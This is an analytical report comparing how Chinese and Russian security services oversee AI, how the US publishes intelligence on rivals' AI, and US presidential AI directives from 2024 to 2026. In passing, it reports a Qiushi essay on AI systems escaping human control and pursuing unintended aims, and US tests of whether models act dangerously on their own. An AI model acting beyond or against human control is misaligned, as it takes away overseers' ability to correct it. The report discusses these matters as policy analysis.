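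## Security services and AI in China and Russia since 2017

Snowden's disclosures led to court rulings, an independent report and a new law because American newspapers, judges and legislators could act against the government's wishes. The Chinese and Russian security services face no comparable checks. Even so, a civilian regulator makes most of the decisions about which AI models companies may release in China, and Russian security bodies approve AI systems only for use by the state and critical industries.

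### Who holds formal power over AI in China

The main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

Seven bodies issued those rules: the CAC, the police ministry, the broadcasting regulator, and the bodies for planning, industry, science and education. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, was not among them.

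"Civilian" here means only that the CAC is not an intelligence agency, the police or the army. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping heads, and its website uses its party title. *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), a commentary in the CAC's journal 中国网信, places internet governance under the centralised leadership of the party's Central Committee.

Other civilian bodies write technical standards. According to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026), the industry ministry has produced nearly 200 AI standards and is organising ethics reviews in several cities. The market regulator has led work on 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, reviews foreign investment and has announced plans for a national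 AI law.

The party's Central National Security Commission, also under Xi, sets the general direction for all of them. In May 2023 it called for better security governance of AI. The government white paper *新时代的中国国家安全* (国务院新闻办公室, 2025) puts "political security" first among national security concerns and calls for the party's absolute leadership over security work. Political security largely means keeping the party in power, so even a purely civilian review of a chatbot serves a security aim.

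### A published test for chatbots

Much of the standard that a Chinese company's model must meet is public. The national cybersecurity standards committee published requirements in February 2024. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

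The NSA's hacking benchmark, by contrast, is classified. But the Chinese test mostly measures risks other than hacking ability. Its first category is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could use a dangerous model internally without this review.

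Even when the standard is public, a company may not learn why its model failed. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its competitors what to change, and approval took months.

### What the Ministry of State Security and the police add

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies ask for the help they need. The law's wording is broad enough to cover a request for a model's weights or its users' conversations, although it does not mention AI.

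Lawyers disagree about how far this duty goes. Defenders of Chinese companies argue that the law creates no unlimited power to demand data, citing the words "in accordance with law" and another article that protects citizens' rights. Critics answer that a company could not realistically ask a Chinese court to enforce those limits against the MSS. The law lets people report abuses to higher authorities, but those authorities belong to the same party-led system. The critics have the stronger argument about what would happen in practice, though it does not show how often the MSS asks AI companies for data.

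Chinese police have more routine powers. A 2018 regulation lets officers enter internet companies' premises to check their security, and the Ministry of Public Security co-issued the 2023 rules on generative AI.

The MSS can also join a review that a civilian agency leads. In July 2021 officials from seven bodies, including the MSS and the police, moved into the offices of the ride-hailing company Didi, which had just sold shares in New York. A year later the CAC fined Didi about $1.2 billion. Outsiders could not tell how much the MSS had shaped the decision.

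Reports of software flaws reach the security services by a similar route. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to China's industry ministry within two days. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry's system shares these reports with organisations linked to the MSS. If AI models find many more flaws, this civilian rule could give Chinese intelligence many more ways into foreign computers before the flaws are fixed. This is an inference from the rule, and no public case confirms it.

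China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has written publicly about the laws his ministry can draw on. *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, his essay marking ten years of Xi's national security doctrine, lists the growing body of security law among the decade's main achievements. In September 2026 he wrote about AI in the CAC's journal.

Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China (Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He also warned that Chinese users were leaking sensitive data by entering it into foreign AI products. But his first concern was that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, similarly thinks the party worries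 most about losing political control.

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wanted closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks, and specific AI laws. Chen would have had less need to ask for these in another agency's journal if he already controlled AI policy. But he may equally have been announcing what the leadership had already agreed, since Chinese ministers seldom lobby in public.

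### Keeping people and technology in China

Chinese officials have more direct power over the people who build AI than over any single model. Border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 allow exit bans on citizens who break technology export or import rules in a way that endangers "industrial or technological security". A citizen who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after returning, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026). The CAC said ordinary travellers had nothing to fear.

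Reported controls on AI staff go further because they apply to people who are not accused of anything. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) reports that start-up founders, managers, and leading researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba need Beijing's permission even for short private trips abroad. Antipov's *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома. Ограничения на выезд распространили на семьи* (2026) also reports that the authorities extended the requirement to families in September 2026. These accounts rest on press reporting, not on a published rule, so a researcher refused permission may have no stated criterion to dispute.

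The best-known blocked deal was Meta's agreed purchase of Manus, an AI start-up based in Singapore with Chinese roots. In April 2026, the foreign investment review office of the NDRC, China's planning agency, stopped the purchase on security grounds. A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review. The MSS had no visible part in blocking the deal, though the travel ban probably needed help from the border police.

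### The legislation promised in November 2026

China still has no single national law on AI. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, told a press conference that the country would speed up work on a comprehensive one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The plans include safety standards covering AI systems from development to use, but no timetable (AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026)). Standards for development could cover models that companies do not release, which the 2023 rules leave out.

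About two weeks later *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published an essay on losing control of AI. According to the essay, an "intelligence explosion", or very rapid rise in AI's abilities, might leave systems pursuing aims that people never intended and put humanity's survival at risk. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said no Chinese publication of such standing had described existential risk so strongly. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that the essay does not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

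Both steps are weak evidence of civilian rather than security control. A planning agency announced the law, and the fear of losing control of AI has come mainly from civilian officials and party theorists. The day after Chen's article appeared, the CAC released a new version of its AI governance framework that treats loss of control as a core risk. Loss of control is not among Chen's six risks, as Martin lists them. But the framework is only guidance, and *Qiushi* has no power over companies.

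The draft law will be better evidence. It could give the MSS a vote on which models companies may release, or put the ministry in charge of the monitoring platform that Chen wants. If it leaves approval with the CAC and gives the MSS only a right to be consulted, the current division of work will continue.

### Why civilian regulators matter more than outsiders assume

A developer in Beijing needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China to launch a chatbot, follows the industry ministry's standards, and may need the National Development and Reform Commission's consent to sell the company. The National Intelligence Law explains little about these ordinary decisions. Foreign commentators often conclude from the law that the Ministry of State Security can control any company, which may be true in an emergency.

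Civilian regulators have also changed their minds in public. In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft generative AI rules that would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful. Chinese companies and academics objected that nobody could do this for billions of pages. The final version, published three months later, required only that companies take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted research that does not reach the public. Sheehan's 2023 study of how China makes AI rules found that scholars, companies and think tanks had shaped the rules before officials signed them.

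In Bovens's terms, the companies had a limited chance to ask for reasons but no power to impose consequences. Anyone can still compare the two drafts, which nobody can do for a secret request from an intelligence agency.

The MSS probably stays in the background because the party wants both economic growth and political control, and relies on civilian agencies to balance them. If so, the MSS matters most when data, people or technology might leave the country. The Didi review shows that the MSS can also get what it wants without appearing, but that does not easily explain why the regulators relaxed rules that a security service would presumably have preferred strict.

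### Russia's security bodies and the approval of AI

The Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the Soviet KGB inside Russia, hunts spies, investigates crimes against the state and licenses encryption. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), a technical regulator within the defence ministry, certifies security software and sets rules for protecting government systems. It does not recruit spies or intercept messages.

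A Russian law passed in July 2017 gave FSTEC and the FSB roles in protecting critical infrastructure, such as banks, power stations and hospitals. FSTEC supervises the owners' security measures, while the FSB runs the national system for detecting cyberattacks. FSTEC rules in force since March 2026 extend to AI in government systems and bar agencies from passing restricted information to a model's developer, even to improve the model.

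The draft framework law on AI that Russia's digital ministry published in March 2026 would require government systems and critical infrastructure to use "trusted" models, which would have to meet security requirements from the FSB and FSTEC. It would also let the government restrict foreign AI services. A developer that failed the security checks could still sell a chatbot to the public, but it would lose the state and much of heavy industry as customers.

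### The FSB's access to data

Russian telecommunications companies must install equipment, known as SORM, that lets the FSB intercept traffic directly. Officers need a court order, but they do not have to show it to the company. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that this arrangement violated the right to privacy, partly because officers had the technical means to intercept communications without a court order. The court has no jurisdiction over Russia's actions after September 2022.

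Russian laws passed in 2016 require telecommunications companies to keep the content of messages for up to six months and records of who contacted whom for three years. Messaging services must also help the FSB decrypt messages. Telegram refused in 2017, and Russia tried to block it from 2018 to 2020. Judging from its powers over other services, the FSB could probably obtain what people type into a Russian chatbot by similar means.

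### Treason cases against scientists

Since 2012 the Russian definition of treason has covered assistance to a foreign state or organisation against Russia's security, even if it involves no state secrets. The maximum sentence became life imprisonment in 2023. Courts hear the evidence in closed session.

The FSB arrested and charged three hypersonic flight researchers from one institute in Novosibirsk in 2022 and 2023. One of them, Anatoly Maslov, was sentenced to 14 years in prison in May 2024, and the institute's director, Alexander Shiplyuk, was sentenced to 15 that September. Their colleagues wrote in an open letter that the institute had followed official procedure by repeatedly checking the men's papers and talks, and had found nothing restricted in them.

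Ilya Sachkov, who founded the cybersecurity company Group-IB, worked in a field closer to AI. A Moscow court sentenced him to 14 years for treason in July 2023, after a closed trial in which he denied the charge. The public has never seen the evidence, so it cannot tell whether he was guilty, innocent, or prosecuted for being troublesome.

No comparable case is known to involve an AI model. But AI researchers in Moscow know that their employer's clearance may not protect them if they share results with a foreign colleague, so the FSB can discourage research without banning it.

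### How the two countries fare on the four-part test

The table applies the test for a de facto governor to the intelligence agencies. It also includes FSTEC because FSTEC shares approval work with the FSB. Each entry states what kind of evidence supports it.

| Condition | China: Ministry of State Security | Russia: FSB and FSTEC |
|---|---|---|
| Sets or applies the standard | Not for public chatbots, which the CAC approves (law) | Partly, for government systems (law); more widely under the proposed AI law (draft) |
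| Has access that others lack | It can demand help and secrecy (law); its access to unreleased models is unknown (inference) | The FSB can reach communications (law) and probably chatbot data (inference) |
| Can delay or stop a model | Probably, through joint reviews or pressure on staff (inference); no public case | Yes, by refusing approval for government use (law); elsewhere through fear of prosecution (inference) |
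| Faces no outside review | Met: courts and parliament answer to the party (law and practice) | Met in practice: courts rarely resist the FSB (reporting) |

On this evidence, the MSS is not the de facto governor of Chinese AI, though it could probably stop a model if the leadership wanted it to. The CAC comes closer to meeting the conditions but is not an intelligence agency. In Russia, the FSB and FSTEC have more formal control over approvals, but mainly for systems the state uses. Russia's best-known models, from the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, are well behind the frontier, so these bodies have little frontier AI to govern.

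### Comparison with the United States

American courts defer heavily to the government on security matters, but Judge Ali ruled against the president over Mark Zaid's clearance. A Chinese or Russian lawyer could not expect to win such a case. Neither country has an opposition party that can question intelligence officials in committee, as Senator Warner does. An American reporter could report on the NSA's secret scrutiny of AI models and keep working. By contrast, a Russian court sentenced Evan Gershkovich of The Wall Street Journal to 16 years for espionage in 2024, before a prisoner exchange freed him.

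Some American practices superficially resemble Chinese ones but leave companies and researchers more freedom to resist. US law can also force a company to hand over data in secret, but the company can challenge the order before a judge, as Yahoo did unsuccessfully in 2007 and 2008. The clearance rule that the NSA was considering for cryptography would keep some people out of sensitive work, but an American researcher could refuse the clearance, change jobs and travel. A Chinese researcher on a travel list may be unable to leave the country, even after resigning.

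No published Chinese rule gives the MSS a power like the NSA director's over covered frontier models. An intelligence agency therefore has a larger acknowledged role in setting and applying the test in the United States than in China, and on this narrow matter the comparison does not favour the United States.

The lack of a known case of a security service secretly delaying a model is much weaker evidence of restraint in China than it would be in the United States, because the two governments differ in what they let people find out. If the NSA secretly delayed a model, an engineer might talk to a reporter, a customer might complain to a senator, or an advocacy group might sue for the records. If the MSS did the same, a Chinese company would have a legal duty to keep quiet and no independent newspaper to tell.

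## Publishing secret intelligence on purpose, from Ukraine in 2022 to AI

Chinese security services publish very little, so outsiders learn about Chinese conduct in AI partly from what American officials choose to release. Strategic declassification means publishing secret intelligence to influence rivals, allies or the public. The best-documented recent case is the American and British effort to expose Russia's plans before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

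### How the United States and Britain exposed Russia's plans

President Joe Biden first tried private warnings. In early November 2021 he sent William Burns, the CIA's director, to Moscow, where Burns told Vladimir Putin by telephone that the United States believed an invasion was coming. Putin ignored the warning and complained about an American warship in the Black Sea, according to Taipei Times (2026). Later that month Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of NATO's 30 members. According to *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College (Jones, 2026), French and German officials doubted her assessment and wanted more proof, but the United States withheld some of its evidence for fear of exposing its sources.

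Biden then decided to go public. Several of his advisers had been in government in 2014, when Russian soldiers in unmarked uniforms seized Crimea, and they expected Russia to invent a pretext again. The main releases described specific plans:

- **3 December 2021:** Officials gave The Washington Post a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs. They expected an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops.
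- **14 January 2022:** The Pentagon said Russia had sent operatives to stage a fake attack on Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine.
- **20 January:** The administration named four Ukrainians, two of them members of parliament, as working for Russia.
- **3 February:** The State Department described a planned propaganda video with corpses and actors posing as mourners. Britain said its own analysis agreed.

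The two governments also quickly blamed Russian intelligence for cyberattacks and tweeted about possible troop movements. A person familiar with the strategy told Stars and Stripes (2022) that the main aim was to make people sceptical of any staged incident, rather than to make them believe every American claim.

The effort helped most with allies. Those who doubted the intelligence never fully accepted it, but after about a month of briefings they agreed to start planning in case it was right. That gave NATO time to prepare sanctions and weapons deliveries. Outsiders could also check part of the story, because commercial satellites had photographed the Russian forces.

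The releases did not stop the invasion. Biden had ruled out sending American troops, and Putin expected a quick victory and thought Russia could survive sanctions. Jones argues that exposing Russia's plans disrupted and delayed them, but outsiders do not know the original timetable. Arab News' *US intel predicted Russia’s invasion plans. Did it matter?* noted at the time that people could debate the question for years.

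Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, feared that the public warnings would cause an economic panic. American officials named a likely date for the attack, and when it passed without one, they gave vaguer time ranges. The agencies correctly predicted that Russia would invade but wrongly expected its army to take Kyiv within days, so one accurate warning is weak evidence that the next estimate will be right.

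### The 2003 presentation at the United Nations

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used many of the same techniques to argue that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. He played intercepted conversations to the UN Security Council, showed satellite photographs and said that solid sources supported every statement.

Powell's account of mobile weapons laboratories relied heavily on Curveball, a defector whose story proved false. German intelligence controlled access to Curveball, and the CIA had not been able to question him. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had already warned that another of Powell's sources was a fabricator. Powell did say that experts disagreed about whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but not that the doubters included his own department's intelligence bureau and the Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge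 specialists.

International inspectors were working in Iraq at the time and could check the intelligence. On 7 March their nuclear chief, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The government that had published the intelligence did not wait for them to finish, and the invasion began within two weeks.

The Ukraine claims were easier to test than Powell's claims about Iraq because they concerned a visible army and an attack that would soon either happen or not. Powell's claims concerned hidden weapons, so a failure to find them could always mean that Iraq had hidden them well. A claim that a foreign laboratory secretly has a dangerous AI model is hard to test for the same reason. If the claim leads to sabotage, people may never find out whether it was true.

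### How officials turn a secret into a public statement

By early 2024 the White House had made these releases routine. About once a week, its staff asked Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, for permission to try to publish a piece of intelligence, according to *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024). The request then went to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which agreed on wording with the agency that had produced the intelligence, TIME reported.

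Suppose an American agency intercepts a call in which two engineers at a foreign laboratory say their new model has broken into a bank's network. The published version might say only that "a leading foreign laboratory has a model with advanced hacking ability". That wording hides which phone the agency was listening to, but it also omits what readers would need to judge the claim, such as whether the engineers were boasting or whether the "bank" was a simulation.

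Even after careful editing, every release shows the rival which person or organisation the United States is watching, as Jones points out, and the rival can then tighten its security. Officials must weigh the gain against the risk of losing the source. Burns defended the Ukraine releases but wanted the practice to remain "the exception, not the rule".

The Biden administration adopted eight principles for deciding whether to release intelligence. Among other things, officials had to weigh the policy benefit against the risk to sources and offer information the public could not get elsewhere. A release also had to "support a defined policy objective". This rule is sensible for diplomacy but poor for informing the public, because intelligence that casts doubt on a policy would rarely qualify. The same officials decide what to publish and what to withhold. The agencies can object that a text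 would expose a source, but their role does not include checking whether it fairly represents all the intelligence on the subject.

### Accusations that Chinese companies copied American models

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. His memo said the government had information showing this, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. He promised to share information with American companies. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted the plan would worry Chinese laboratories.

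A much more detailed accusation followed on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models that each had allegedly copied. Moonshot alone had allegedly used 18, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies described fake accounts, resellers that removed identifying data, and systems that switched to another route when a provider blocked one. They also said that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

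American AI companies can check much of this against their own customer records, and probably supplied some of it. The public cannot see those records, and the companies would gain from restrictions on Chinese rivals, so independent confirmation would help. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is common in the industry and often legitimate, so their case depends on showing that this distillation was deceptive and large in scale.

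The claim about the Chinese government is harder to check. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). "Likely" leaves room for doubt, and knowing about a campaign is different from ordering it. CyberScoop went further, reporting that Chinese leaders "tacitly encouraged" the practice. Customer records could not settle the matter, but the agencies may have secret evidence that could.

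The agencies also publicly suggested that AI providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A customer wrongly suspected would receive worse answers, might never know it, and would have no decision to appeal.

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Both releases came before diplomatic meetings. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that President Trump was about to visit Beijing in April, and ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that the September advisory preceded planned talks. Officials may have wanted leverage, or the timing may have been a coincidence. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how long the agencies had held the evidence.

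### Tests that other people can repeat

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are easier for outsiders to check than secret intelligence. Many of these models have open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download them and run similar tests. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A researcher in Brazil could test this finding without a security clearance, though repeating the evaluation exactly would require CAISI's questions and scoring rules, which testers sometimes withhold.

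Intelligence services can publish repeatable evidence too. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy. Readers can check that claim by questioning the model, without having to trust the agency.

Few organisations repeat the tests. The same article says Microsoft is the only major American provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, before hosting it. Microsoft's documentation now says it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly.

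Officials can also be selective about tests that contain no secrets. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do, according to Just Security. When CAISI published a DeepSeek evaluation later in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST. Readers could at least compare his claim with the scores, which they could not have done with a politician's summary of a secret estimate.

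### Whether to publish more about rivals' AI

The public case for restrictions is stronger when people can examine the evidence. In April 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would require assessments of distillation, create a public list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them. Legislators and voters can hardly judge whether these sanctions are proportionate if they know only that officials are worried.

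Allies may also need evidence before they act. American and British testers jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July 2026, between its launch on the 16th and the planned release of its weights by the 27th. Just Security recommends making such joint assessments routine, partly because China would find it harder to dismiss the resulting restrictions as American protectionism. The French and German reaction in 2021 supports this advice because an ally that helped produce the evidence does not have to trust an unnamed source.

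A third purpose of publishing intelligence is to warn the rival. Publication in 2022 did not stop a determined Russian government from invading Ukraine, but a Chinese developer may respond differently to a published safety flaw, because it could fix the flaw without giving up anything it wants. Naming companies over distillation is less likely to work unless the United States also blocks their access or penalizes them, because copying is profitable.

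Publication can also destroy the source. The September advisory revealed to distillers which of their routes the agencies had found, and the distillers already had ways to switch to others. But companies that had not known about those routes could now close them, so the release may still have been worthwhile. Publishing an intercepted conversation from inside a laboratory would be harder to justify, because few outsiders could act on the information and the intercept might be irreplaceable.

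Releases could also speed up the AI race. If American officials announced that a Chinese laboratory was three months behind, American companies might shorten their safety tests to stay ahead, and Chinese officials might spend more to catch up. Secret estimates can have this effect on governments too, but public ones add pressure from investors and voters. The "missile gap" of the 1950s shows that such pressure can build even when the rival has no lead.

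These objections are much stronger against releasing intelligence than against releasing tests. A test of a downloadable model exposes no spy, and the rival can run it too. The government should therefore publish such tests by default, except for details that would help attackers. Burns's preference for rare releases seems right for intelligence about laboratories' private plans, provided officials do not then cite the unpublished part as proof.

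### Ways to make releases less selective

Congress could require officials to publish an unclassified summary of intelligence on rivals' AI on a fixed schedule, so that they could not wait for a convenient moment. The annual threat assessment already appears on a schedule, yet the 2026 edition left out the size of the American lead. Congress would therefore also need to specify questions the summary must answer, such as how large the gap is, how confident analysts are, and what has changed since the last report.

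A publication deadline might be enough for CAISI if it also had to announce which models it planned to test. If it had been required to publish every completed evaluation within 60 days, whatever the result, the early DeepSeek-R1 findings could not have stayed in the department for months. Without the announcements, officials could avoid an unwelcome result by never ordering the evaluation.

Summaries should include dissents and name the agencies that disagree. Powell told his audience that there was a dispute about the tubes, but they could have judged it better if he had said that the centrifuge specialists were among the doubters. When describing a dissent would reveal a source, the summary could say only that there was a dissent.

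Someone outside the White House also needs to compare the public text with the secret one. The intelligence committees can do this, but the Senate committee's comparison for Iraq came five years after the invasion. A review within weeks of each major release would be more useful. The reviewers could say whether the public version summarized the secret one fairly, without revealing what it left out.

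A fixed schedule has a drawback that Flerov would have recognised. If the agencies answered the same question every year and then declined, a rival would suspect that they had learned something new. The agencies could reduce this risk by leaving out a few sensitive questions from the start, but the public would then never get answers to them.

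## The classified parts of US directives on AI, 2024 to 2026

Presidents also decide how much of their own instructions on AI to publish. A presidential directive is a written order to government agencies on national security. Unlike an executive order, it does not have to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the president can classify all of it, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025). EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is an advocacy group that has sued to have such documents released.

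Two directives have set the general rules for AI in national security. President Biden signed the first, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), on 24 October 2024. President Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Both have long public texts. Biden's also had a classified annex, and Trump promised one for his.

### What the 2024 directive required

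NSM-25 divided the testing of frontier models between the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, and agencies that work in secret. The institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025, became the government's main contact for AI developers and led voluntary, unclassified tests of models before their release. It was to test whether a model could help people hack computers or make biological or chemical weapons, and whether the model could act dangerously on its own. The Energy Department led the nuclear tests. The NSA had 120 days to develop fast classified tests of hacking ability.

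Two further rules connected the secret tests to the civilian institute. Any agency that tested a model had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, as far as classification allowed. If an agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, it was to inform the developer mainly through the institute. A company would therefore normally have heard about a worrying NSA result from the institute, which had its own test results for comparison.

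In comments for Just Security, Ashley Deeks, who later wrote *The Double Black Box*, praised the classified NSA testing and the directive's attention to whistleblowers.

The public text gives one example of what the annex covered: countering adversaries' use of AI that threatens US security. Officials told reporters that the annex mainly dealt with such threats, according to SpaceDaily. Four months earlier, White House official Maher Bitar had said that part of the directive would stay classified, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Civil society groups complained in a letter that the public knew little about the AI the FBI, NSA and CIA were already using.

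A directive stays in force under the next president unless that president rescinds or replaces it, according to FAS. NSM-25 and its annex therefore formally bound the agencies for more than 16 months of Trump's second term.

### What changed in June 2026

The White House addressed NSPM-11 to 15 senior officials, not including the commerce secretary. The directive mostly concerns how national security agencies buy, use and protect AI. It has no rules for testing commercial models for danger to the public, a subject Trump had covered three days earlier in Executive Order 14409.

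| | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | The Commerce Department's institute, for contact with developers | No single lead; most tasks go to the defence secretary, the DNI and the NSA's director |
| Testing | Voluntary unclassified tests by the institute; classified tests by the NSA, the Energy Department and others | Tests of the systems that national security agencies use, with standard methods due by early October |
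| Rights safeguards | A framework with banned uses and extra checks on "high impact" uses | A general ban on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance; a governance policy due within 90 days |
| Reporting duties | Yearly reports to the president for at least five years, including on the annex | Reports to two White House advisers when an agency exempts a company from the contract rules; the governance policy must add others |
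| Secret parts | An annex, mainly on adversaries | An annex due by 3 September 2026, on unspecified "sensitive national security issues" |

The contract rules require agencies to drop companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. One of these policies is that no supplier may be able to disable or significantly change an AI system without the government's approval if the armed forces depend on it.

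Biden wanted the intelligence agencies to get better at spotting foreign threats to the American AI industry. Trump ordered the DNI to prioritise foreign AI itself, from chips to applications, and foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. That wording would cover a Chinese plan to overtake American laboratories, but it might also cover a European safety rule that cost American companies sales.

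NSPM-11 also included the NSA's AI Security Center in the partnerships with "willing" companies. Besides vetting staff, the agencies may share threat intelligence, work with the companies to attack models and find weaknesses, and help protect data centres. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that the FBI and the DNI's office were also to build close relationships with AI developers.

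An agency that helps guard a data centre could learn a lot about the company's unreleased models. The partnerships therefore bring the NSA closer to meeting the second condition for a de facto governor, which is access that others lack. Nothing in the public text lets the NSA set standards for commercial models or delay their release. A week later, Trump signed NSPM-12, which expanded the agency's cybersecurity authority, but only over the government's most sensitive systems, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*.

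### The dispute over safeguards

Four days after Trump signed NSPM-11, EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that the memorandum contained nothing to replace the framework issued under NSM-25. That framework had banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. EPIC also criticised the memorandum's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have legal protections too.

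The objection about citizens matters less in law, since a directive cannot take away rights that the Constitution or a statute grants, though an official who relied on the directive alone might misunderstand those rights. EPIC's objection about the framework is stronger, because a list of specific prohibitions on agencies ended immediately, while the new governance policy was not due for 90 days. But that policy could restore some of the lost protections, since Trump wanted it to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, and those rules require extra checks on high-impact uses.

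In its defence, the administration argues in the White House's *Fact Sheet* that NSM-25 slowed AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces too dependent on single suppliers. Under NSPM-11, agencies are to get the best models quickly from several companies, and commanders and agency heads are accountable for how their people use them. The administration also published the whole main text of NSPM-11, which allowed EPIC to compare it with Biden's.

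Some outside groups welcomed the directive. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, approved of its plans to update military AI policies and hire technical experts. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw it as a sign of greater caution, partly because it requires agencies to test their AI systems thoroughly.

This directive makes commanders and agency heads responsible for explaining mistakes, but only to their superiors and ultimately to the president. Biden's NSM-25 required much more reporting, but those reports also went to the president. Neither public text requires agencies to report to Congress or anyone else outside the executive branch.

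*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, contains assessments by two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer before Gabbard revoked his clearance in 2025. He argues that Biden's approach sent the testing of frontier models through a civilian body, whereas Trump's brings it inside the national security agencies. This slightly overstates the contrast, because NSM-25 already left agencies to do their own testing of AI they might use. The clearer loss is that NSPM-11 does not repeat the duty to share results with the civilian institute.

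Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy. He mainly questions whether people will trust this White House to carry it out, since the administration has acted as though executive power had no limits.

Nguyen also asks who decides what counts as lawful use of AI. The question arose when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits and to write the directive's main safeguards into law. Safeguards in law would be much more durable than those in a directive, since Trump rescinded NSM-25 and the guidance that went with it in one sentence.

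### Whether the new annex exists

NSPM-11 does not name the official who must issue the annex or the subjects it will cover. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* noted in June that the annex's contents were not public. Small Wars Journal (2026) listed the annex among the tasks due within 90 days. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public confirmation that the White House had issued it.

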